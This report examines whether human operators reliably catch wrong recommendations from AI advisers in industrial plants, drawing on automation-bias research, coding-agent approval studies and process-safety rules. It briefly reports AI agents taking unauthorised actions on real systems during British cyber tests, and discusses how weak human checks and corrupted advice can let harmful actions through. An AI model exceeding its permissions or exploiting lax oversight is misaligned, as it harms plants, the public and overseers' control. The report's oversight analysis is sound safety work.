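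The fix study is more convincing than Kraishan's. It included hand checks on samples of the fixes, and it compared agents with people in the same repositories (the stores that hold each project's code), where the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Kraishan's method appears to count any revert-style change to the file that the pull request altered most, including reverts of somebody else's work. His Codex figure also covers many repositories that aren't in the human sample. Neither study can count errors that nobody has found.

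*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran code-analysis software on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents, rather than waiting for somebody to notice problems. Most of the problems the fixes introduced were poor coding practices. Outright bugs were less common but often severe. The paper concludes that a merge isn't a reliable sign of good code. However, analysis software finds only the kinds of problem it has rules for.

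Automated reviewers can find many errors that people overlook. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to public code that each contained an error people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the errors before merging, and the rest were discovered afterwards. The best AI reviewer found 64 per cent of the errors that human reviewers had missed and 80 per cent of those they had caught.

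Yang and colleagues selected the errors according to whether people had caught them, so these percentages don't measure whether AI or people review better overall. Many of the changes also predate AI agents. But the 20 per cent that the AI missed shows what a human reviewer can add. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed only 4 per cent of the commands that testers caught (six of 143). People seem to add more to an automated check when they read a finished change than when they click through prompts in the middle of other work.

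### Whether people review AI-written code less

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 59 per cent had only AI reviewers. Much of this lack of human review reflects which projects use AI agents, rather than neglect of AI-written code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, their figures imply that a person reviewed about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of people's.

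About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with less than 2 per cent of those on human-written code, so the reviews weren't quite equivalent.

At larger organisations, the gap in review rates is modest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, the review rate for code with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other code. Reviewers also seem to have less time for all code, since by June 2026 their comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 per cent of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46 per cent for other code.

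When people do discuss AI-written code, they don't seem lenient. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first. Survey answers call for some caution, because Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions. Still, the evidence points more to a shortage of reviewers' time than to blind trust in AI.

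None of these studies ran a seeded test on people reviewing AI-written code, so they don't provide a wrong-acceptance rate for finished code.

### Which findings may carry over to a control room

Developers and plant operators both approve AI proposals, but under different conditions:

| | Developer with a coding assistant | Operator with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Dozens or hundreds a day | Eight a day at Wilmington, but an upset can require hundreds of interventions an hour |
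| Time pressure | A prompt can usually wait, though the work stalls | Hours for many doses, minutes before a dip in steam pressure |
| Reversibility | Developers can restore earlier code, but not always deleted data or a leaked password | Operators can restore a setpoint, but can't recall water that has left the plant |
| Training | Varies widely, with no licence needed to approve a command | Usually specific to the process, with a licence for reactor operators |
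| Feedback after an error | Automated tests may fail within minutes, but some bugs stay hidden for months | About 30 minutes for filter pressure, up to three days for bacteria, months for filter damage |

The drop in detection after 50 prompts probably doesn't apply to an operator who receives eight recommendations a day, because 50 would take about six days to arrive, with hours of other work in between. The drop could well apply during a start-up if the adviser made a recommendation for each of the hundreds of interventions. An operator could then receive 50 within half an hour, when a wrong action might do the most damage.

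The 13.6 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to any plant. Operators generally know their process better than the testers knew the code, and a bad decision affects the place where they work. But operators get feedback slowly, which is a disadvantage. A developer whose command breaks something may find out within minutes and be more careful with the next prompt.

The experience of the company that He and colleagues studied is more likely to apply to plant operators, because it depends on how much people can read in a day. Even a conscientious operator would have to check less carefully or skip some checks if he received a recommendation every five minutes.

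Revert rates have the same weakness at plants, because operators undo a recommended change only if they notice something wrong. Jar tests on stored river water don't depend on operators noticing a problem.

The success of Anthropic's automated check is harder to apply to water treatment plants. Its test used clearly dangerous commands, so the check could detect many of them from the command and the user's instructions. A similar check couldn't detect a believable but wrong coagulant dose without information about the river.

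AI code reviewers have a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on one large company's private code, partly because finding the errors there more often required knowledge of the wider project. An automated check on doses could likewise miss an error that an operator would catch because they know the turbidity probe is out for cleaning.

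## What the boundary still prevents when all advice is accepted

Suppose an operator carries out every recommendation, so that *w*, the wrong-acceptance rate, is 100 per cent. The software then determines every setpoint it advises on, as it would with write access. But the operator still has to make each change himself, and he types slowly, can operate only certain equipment and is sometimes out of the room. These limits don't depend on his judgement, so they remain even if he has stopped using it.

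### What write access would change

Requiring an operator to type in each dose limits how often it can change. At a plant like Wilmington's, an operator enters one dose every three hours, while software on a five-minute cycle could make 36 changes in that time. If a fault added 1 milligram per litre at every change, the dose would rise in three hours by 1 milligram per litre under the operator and by 36 under the software. A controller that limited how fast the dose could rise would give the same protection, and more dependably, because a supplier can remove the typing by adding a button that accepts everything at once.

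Write access also affects which equipment the software can reach. Engineers can permit it to change only one setpoint, which is in one respect stricter than the advisory-only boundary. Dosing software confined to one setpoint can't stop a pump, but an operator who follows every suggestion from a copilot might stop any pump he is authorised to stop. However, somebody can set up a permission wrongly or widen it later. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026, including 19 during British cyber tests. It is therefore safer to give software no route to the controllers than to rely on it to stay within its permissions. A plant can enforce this with hardware that lets data leave the control network but not enter it, which doesn't depend on the operator's judgement either.

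If nobody is in the control room, a recommendation changes nothing. This prevents a wrong recommendation from doing harm overnight, but it also means the dose stays the same if the river turns muddy and a different dose is needed. Engineers could instead let the software change the dose itself only while an operator is logged in and answers an occasional prompt, and make it hold the last setting otherwise. The operator would still have to be present, but would not have to approve each change.

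An advisory system can also leave more time to notice an error before it changes the dose. Suppose a technician takes the turbidity probe out for cleaning at 10:00, and the software calculates a dose that is much too low. With write access, the software could apply that dose within minutes. If it can only advise, and the operator's next round is at 11:00, it will have replaced the bad recommendation before the operator sees it, provided the probe is back by 10:30. This delay prevents the wrong dose even if the operator checks nothing. Software with write access could do the same by waiting 45 minutes and recalculating before acting, but that would also delay good corrections.

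With write access, software could change several units at once. Suppose it calculates harmful settings for 20 units, and the first change sets off an alarm after five minutes. An operator who needs a minute per unit will have changed about six by then, while the software could have changed all 20. If engineers limited the software to one unit every ten minutes, it would have changed only one before the alarm.

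Technical limits could therefore provide all five kinds of protection, but engineers would have to think of each limit, set it correctly and maintain it. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on an AI's actions even for cooling buildings. Withholding write access provides several crude limits at once without that work, which is a good reason to keep the boundary until the technical limits are in place.

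Some technical limits are worth having even with the boundary in place. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes protective interlocks, which block control actions that might start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system attempts them. An interlock that blocks a dangerous dose works equally well whether the software sends the dose or the operator enters it.

### What the boundary doesn't prevent

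The boundary doesn't stop an operator from following harmful advice that he has the authority to carry out. If he is allowed to set the coagulant dose anywhere between 20 and 60 milligrams per litre, the software in effect can too. Operators often have wider authority than engineers would give software, since they may need to silence an alarm or switch a loop to manual control in an emergency. A copilot that wrongly calls an alarm false could lead an operator to ignore it, even though the copilot itself changes nothing in the plant.

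The boundary also doesn't stop the same error from recurring across shifts or sites. Suppose a company runs 20 waterworks, and during a regional storm each operator working unaided has an independent 5 per cent chance of choosing a harmful dose. On average, one plant per storm gets it wrong. If all 20 operators instead follow a shared model that has a 5 per cent chance of recommending a harmful dose in a storm, the average is the same, but all 20 plants get a harmful dose in about one storm out of 20 and none do in the rest. The company might be able to supply one town with water from elsewhere, but probably not 20 towns at once.

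Shift changes normally give a plant another chance to find a mistake, because someone new looks at the settings. But if the previous operator copied a recommended dose of 44 into the controller, the new operator may see 44 on both the controller and the recommendation screen. The two numbers seem to confirm each other, although both came from the same model.

Finally, false data or an intruder may corrupt the advice. If the operator enters whatever the AI recommends, someone who can alter the sensor readings or the recommendation doesn't need write access to the controller. The operator can detect the problem only with information from another source, such as the separate instruments and direct observation that CISA and its partners recommend.

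### An illustrative risk calculation

The value of the human check depends on what else protects the plant. Suppose an AI adviser makes ten wrong recommendations a year that could each start an upset, a disturbance that takes the process out of its normal range. The plant also has an independent trip, an automatic system that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. The trip fails once in every 100 demands. The yearly rate of upsets that nothing stops is then

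*wrong recommendations per year × w × chance that the trip fails*

| Wrong-acceptance rate, *w* | Demands on the trip per year | Unstopped upsets per year | About one every | Risk reduction from the human check, 1 ÷ *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years | 10 times |
| 86.4% | 8.64 | 0.086 | 12 years | 1.16 times |
| 100% | 10 | 0.1 | 10 years | None |

The human check reduces the risk by a factor of 1/*w*. The 86.4 per cent comes from Anthropic's test of people approving a coding assistant's commands, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate in a plant. If operators checked as poorly as the people in that test, they would add very little to the protection from the trip, whereas a limit that blocked nine out of ten harmful setpoints would reduce the risk tenfold.

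The last row also applies to software with write access if it makes the same ten errors a year. Software that acts every five minutes might make more.

These figures exclude the upsets that operators would start without AI. If unaided operators started three a year and the adviser prevented all of them, the total number of upsets would fall only if *w* was below 30 per cent.

The calculation also depends heavily on the trip being independent. Suppose one of the ten wrong recommendations comes from a faulty sensor that the trip also uses, so that the trip is certain to fail in that case. With full acceptance, the other nine produce 0.09 unstopped upsets a year and the shared sensor adds one, for a total of 1.09, about 11 times the figure in the table. Even operators with a *w* of 10 per cent would let through 0.109 a year, slightly more than operators who accept everything at a plant with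 an independent trip.

### When an operator counts as a protection layer

Process-safety engineers have rules for how much credit to give a person as a safeguard. In a layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something starts a hazard, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. This is the same kind of calculation as the one above, and it is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

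*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group produced in response to the Buncefield fuel-depot explosion, sets three conditions for a protection layer. The layer must be able to prevent the harm by itself, it must be independent of the initial failure and of the other layers, and the plant must be able to audit it, which may include realistic tests. A layer that depends on a person needs a sensor to detect the problem, an alarm to announce it, an operator to decide what to do, and a valve or pump to make the process safe.

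An operator's response to an alarm can meet these conditions. HSE says that plants typically assume an operator will fail to act correctly once in ten demands, and that once in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a plant to claim that a low-integrity alarm function reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, the plant must meet the stricter standards for a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic trips. In a conference abstract, *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Emerson specialist Logerot (2022) says that claiming credit for an operator's response is fairly common, and asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response works 90 per cent of the time.

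Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out detailed conditions for counting an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL), drawing partly on industry guidelines from 2015. An IPL is a safeguard that still works after the failure that caused the hazard, even if the other safeguards have failed too. Operators should usually have more than five minutes to respond if they can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if they have to investigate in the plant. They need written instructions and training for that specific response, and the plant has to show, preferably through drills, that they can carry it out in time.

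These conditions are realistic for a rehearsed response. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at sites in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, in which every operator took the right action in time. Average response times were two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If the drills were independent, 98 successes out of 98 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. However, somebody handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice it. They also didn't test how operators would respond to wrong advice.

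Bridges and colleagues exclude responses that require an operator to diagnose a novel fault. Engineers can't write instructions or run drills for a fault nobody foresaw, so they have no basis for assuming that the operator will succeed nine times in ten. Operators may well be able to deal with unforeseen situations, as people often say in defense of the human step, but that success rate can't be assumed in advance.

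Approving a recommendation is even less likely to qualify. The Process Safety Leadership Group, writing about fuel tanks, says that the basic control system can include the people who carry out normal control. Unless that system meets the relevant safety standard, a plant can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. The same limit applies whether the loop is closed or relies on an operator. This is close to the argument that an operator who enters every recommended setpoint acts as an actuator.

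The Process Safety Leadership Group also considers software that helps operators fill tanks, for example by warning that a transfer is nearly finished. It says plants shouldn't count these aids as a protection layer, since they typically rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. It also warns plants to check whether operators have come to depend on the aids to tell them when to act, because otherwise the plants could make unrealistic claims about the operators' reliability. An operator who follows every recommendation from an AI adviser seems to be such a case.

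Suppose a plant doesn't count the operator's approval as a safeguard but does count his later response to an alarm. A faulty sensor leads the AI to recommend too little coagulant, and the operator enters the dose. When an alarm then goes off for cloudy water, he asks the AI for the cause. If the AI uses the same faulty reading, its answer may be that the dose is fine and the alarm is probably false. His response then depends on the same sensor and model that caused the problem, so it isn't independent.

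He may also fail to qualify because his own error started the problem. Bridges and colleagues say the plant can't count on an operator to correct a problem he caused by mistake, because whatever led to the error, such as fatigue or lack of knowledge, may still be present. Entering a wrong recommendation is arguably such an error, even though the AI made it first.

An operator who has an AI adviser may still count as a protection layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a tank gauge that fails during filling. The operator in charge could still count if he responds to a separate high-level alarm, because the original failure was not his error. A plant with an AI adviser would have the strongest case for counting the alarm response as a protection layer if the alarm used its own sensor, the response followed written instructions that didn't require consulting the AI, and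 a different operator carried it out.

In the earlier example, an independent response that fails once in ten would reduce the rate at full acceptance from 0.1 to 0.01 unstopped upsets a year. A *w* of 10 per cent would give the same rate, and the plant can test the response with ordinary alarm drills. But if the operator relied on the same AI for the diagnosis and failed nine times in ten, the rate would be 0.09, nine times what the plant would estimate if it still assumed the tenfold reduction.

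### Losing the skill to take over

The operator also has to run the process when the AI fails or reaches its limits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, explains why automation can make this harder. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so operators who have spent years watching an automatic system may be inexperienced again when they take over. They are also likely to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

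The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators who controlled the plant by hand kept a picture of its current state in their heads, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to build that picture. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

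Bainbridge wrote mainly about automatic control, but her short section on advice gives little reason to hope that advisory software avoids the problem by keeping the operator involved. She argued that if the operator merely passes on the computer's instructions, the computer might as well drive a more reliable device. An operator following advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and he gets no practice in thinking. When operators accept all advice, they still do the work of entering changes but lose much of the practice that might have justified it. Handling the numbers could still help them keep track of the process, though she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

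Her paper is an argument with examples rather than an experiment, but later research supports parts of it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If operators are similar, they will still know how to enter a dose but may struggle to work out what it should be.

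More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the AI only highlighted possible growths for them.

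Neither study measured plant operators, but Bridges and colleagues do include practice in a formula for estimating how often an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm. They start from a failure rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by

*practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)²*

where *n* is the number of times a year that the operator practises the response, in drills or real events. They then multiply by further factors for conditions such as stress and fatigue. With monthly practice, the predicted failure rate is about 0.5 per cent before those further factors. With yearly practice it is 2.2 per cent, and with practice once in five years 5.8 per cent. Slight fatigue, which Bridges and colleagues consider normal in the industry, doubles these rates. An operator who practises once in five years would then fail about 11.5 per cent of the time, which is over their 10 per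 cent limit for counting as a protection layer. The formula is their consultancy's own, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

An AI adviser could make such a calculation too optimistic. If a plant counts every alarm an operator handled as practice, it will include those where he only entered what the AI recommended. His record might show 12 responses in a year, though he worked out only one himself. With the correct count, the formula would predict a failure rate more than four times the plant's estimate, and the plant might not discover this until the AI was unavailable.

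## What makes operators better at rejecting wrong advice

A good measure should lower *w*, the share of wrong recommendations that operators carry out, by more than it lowers *r*, the share of sound ones they carry out. Halving *w* halves the number of wrong actions that reach the process, but an operator can achieve that by becoming suspicious of all advice, and then he will also refuse advice that would have helped.

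### Teaching people about errors

The simplest measure is to tell people to check the advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of this on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs in a basic flight simulation. An automated aid gave them instructions on when to press certain buttons, and six of the instructions were wrong. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

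| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and people tend to rely too much on such aids, in two specific ways | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the lesson about typical errors made a clear difference. The difference between "could check" and "must check" may be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction didn't help. Sharing responsibility for monitoring with a second crew member didn't help either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. These results are discouraging for a plant that relies on an on-screen reminder or a second signature.

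The lesson didn't help students notice events the aid hadn't announced. Skitka also doesn't report how often each group followed correct instructions, so the students may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. (Skitka concludes the opposite, that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this doesn't match the reported measure, which is the estimated share of failures.) The lesson may have worked the same way, by making students expect mistakes.

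Letting people experience faulty advice is another way to make them expect it. This seemed to work in the AutoCAMS life-support simulation, where students who had seen the aid fail early on were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. A much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit. In it, 2,784 online workers each checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the others, but both groups judged the remaining seven about equally well.

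The workers apparently got no feedback, which may explain the result. Someone who misses three errors and never hears about them has no reason to become more careful. A plant that uses faulty advice in training should therefore show operators what they missed.

### The effort of refusing

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the workers only had to mark the figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer of the wrong figures.

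The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures. They were right slightly more often overall (68 per cent of the time against 66), though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The effort seems to have made people more likely to accept any advice, good or bad, without making them much worse at telling the two apart.

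The extra acceptances of wrong advice could still matter more at a plant, because they cause the damage. Rejecting a recommended dose also takes extra work there, since the operator may need a jar test to find a better one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's output and another correct it. In a control room, the operator could press a button that keeps the current dose and requests a jar test from the laboratory. Operators would probably reject sound advice more often too, so the laboratory would need time for the extra tests.

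A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect. However, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct figures. General suspicion was a good strategy because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, but it would be a poor one at a plant where one recommendation in 100 is wrong.

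### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who has already chosen a dose can compare it with the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two related ones on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong in a quarter of cases.

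Some workers saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think. One had them decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise their choice, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the other figures.

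| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of sound advice by only about five, so people were better at telling the two apart. When the advice was wrong, though, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance.

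Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs and reported their results together, so they gave no separate figure for deciding first. Part of the benefit may have come from people who never clicked to see the wrong advice. Deciding first does not fully protect against wrong advice, because the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates on an AI's advice had also made their own estimates first.

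Even a favourable result like this can be expensive at a plant. Out of *N* recommendations, of which a share *e* is wrong, a measure has two effects:

*wrong actions prevented = N × e × fall in w*

*sound actions lost = N × (1 − e) × fall in r*

In the experiment, a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. At that rate, a 16-point fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations and a five-point fall in acceptance of sound ones would prevent 40 wrong actions and lose about 38 sound ones per 1,000 recommendations. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the same falls would prevent 1.6 wrong actions and lose about 50 sound ones, or roughly 31 sound actions lost for each wrong one prevented. That may be worthwhile if a wrong dose could make people ill and refusing a sound one only wastes chemicals. It would be hard to justify for routine adjustments, so a plant should probably make operators decide first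 only when a mistake would be serious.

The improvement also took more effort. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do better against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted less. On the full decision, the designs mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

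*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. An operator dealing with hundreds of interventions an hour during a start-up couldn't write down his own answer before each one.

### Holding people accountable

People might check more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability can improve performance with automation. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable, unless the researchers held them accountable. A plant would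 probably not install an adviser as unreliable as either aid.

Accountability helped professional pilots less. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable during simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

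It's unclear whether feeling accountable makes pilots careful or careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the pilot results give little support to the idea that a supplier can improve checking by telling users they are responsible for it. The people who made fewer errors felt accountable for how they used the automation, so a plant might do better to ask operators how they checked a recommendation than to blame them for bad results, though these studies didn't test that.

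### Explanations that an operator can check

An explanation can fail in its purpose of helping people see when the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the explanation gave the carbohydrate saving and the similarity in flavour for each suggested replacement. When the AI had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, the explanation gave the same kind of information about the wrong ingredient, and only 8 per cent of people chose correctly.

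All the advice in that experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether the explanations did harm or merely failed to help. Buçinca and colleagues think people often take an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content. If so, explanations would make people more likely to agree with both right and wrong advice.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security software, summarises research on people's over-reliance on AI. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The emissions experiment also suggests that ease of checking matters. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the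 accounting rules to spot.

If a waterworks' turbidity sensor is dirty, "36 because turbidity has risen" is a poor explanation for a recommendation, since it gives a false reading as the reason. Showing the reading next to one from a second instrument, with the date the sensor was last cleaned, would be more useful. An operator could check that in seconds. Forecasts are harder to check, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that, in their survey, most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions.

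### Asking less often

People who have fewer recommendations to answer can spend longer on each. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which suggests but doesn't prove that a lighter load would help. None of these experiments tested this directly by randomly assigning some people fewer requests and counting how many wrong ones they accepted. Workers in the emissions experiment checked only ten figures each, too few to show much fatigue.

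Operators could spend longer checking each recommendation if they had fewer to review. Suppose they spend ten hours on 1,000 recommendations, or 36 seconds on each, and ten are wrong. If the plant lets the software make the 800 smallest changes by itself, operators have three minutes for each of the other 200. If eight of the ten wrong recommendations are among those 200, then 4 per cent of the advice operators see is wrong, up from 1 per cent, so errors are less of a surprise.

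But the other two wrong changes now go ahead without a check. If operators used to follow half of all wrong advice, they would have to follow fewer than three of the remaining eight wrong recommendations for the total number of wrong changes made to fall. The plant would also need limits that keep the small automatic changes harmless.

Engineers could instead set the software to make a recommendation only when it is fairly confident. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) calls such an AI "restrained", as opposed to a "zealous" one designed to miss nothing. A restrained AI would recommend fewer of the necessary changes, and an operator who waits for its advice would miss the rest.

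### A furnace display that makes no recommendation

An operator can't approve a recommendation by routine if the software doesn't make one. *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that researchers at JFE Steel and Delft University of Technology designed on this principle. The operator tries out changes to the air blast, coke and powdered coal on the display, which predicts, for the next 40 hours, the iron temperature, production, carbon use and pressure drop across the furnace, which can damage equipment if too high.

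A full simulation would be too slow for this, so the display starts from a forecast in which nothing changes and adds the effect of each change:

*predicted result = forecast with no change + sum of (size of each change × its effect per unit)*

In one example, the operator makes every choice himself. The iron is about 15 °C too hot and production is slightly too low. He tries cutting the coke by 20 kilograms per tonne of iron, but the display predicts that the iron will become much too cold and production too high. He then adds coal, timed for eight hours later because the coke cut takes effect slowly. This corrects the temperature but leaves production too low. A stronger air blast brings production up to target, with the pressure drop still below its limit.

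A diagram of the furnace's mass and energy balances shows why these effects occur. Extra coal uses oxygen that would otherwise burn coke, so the coke burns more slowly, less ore moves down the furnace, and production falls. About the same amount of heat goes into less iron, so the iron gets hotter. An operator who can see this may notice when a proposed change would cause trouble elsewhere.

Hashimoto and colleagues found that the quick predictions in this example agreed well with their full simulation, but this doesn't show that either matches a real furnace. Earlier work had confirmed the simulation's accuracy for temperature and production, but nobody had checked it for pressure drop. The quick predictions may also be inaccurate when an operator makes several large changes at once. The researchers plan to test the display with people in a simulator but haven't done so yet, which leaves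 it unknown whether the display improves operators' decisions or how much time and effort it takes to use.

Operators could also come to trust the predictions as uncritically as they might trust a recommendation. The researchers eventually want to combine the display with JFE's automatic controls. If both use the same model of the furnace, an error in the model could make a wrong action look right on the display too. Trying out several changes on the display also takes time. Operators have enough time on a furnace that responds over hours, but not when steam pressure will dip in ten minutes.

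### Tests on working operators

None of these studies tested a measure on working plant operators. The closest was a test of accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, where imposing it made no significant difference. The clearest reductions in wrong acceptances came from teaching students about typical errors and from making online workers think before following advice.

A plant could run its own trial by giving the training to some operators first and seeding the same errors for everyone. It would need to show about 93 seeded errors to trained operators and 93 to untrained ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in *w* from 50 to 30 per cent, even if every result were independent. With six operators who each see one seeded error every two weeks, that would take about 14 months. The plant could tell much sooner, from ordinary recommendations, whether the trained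 operators had also begun to refuse more sound advice.
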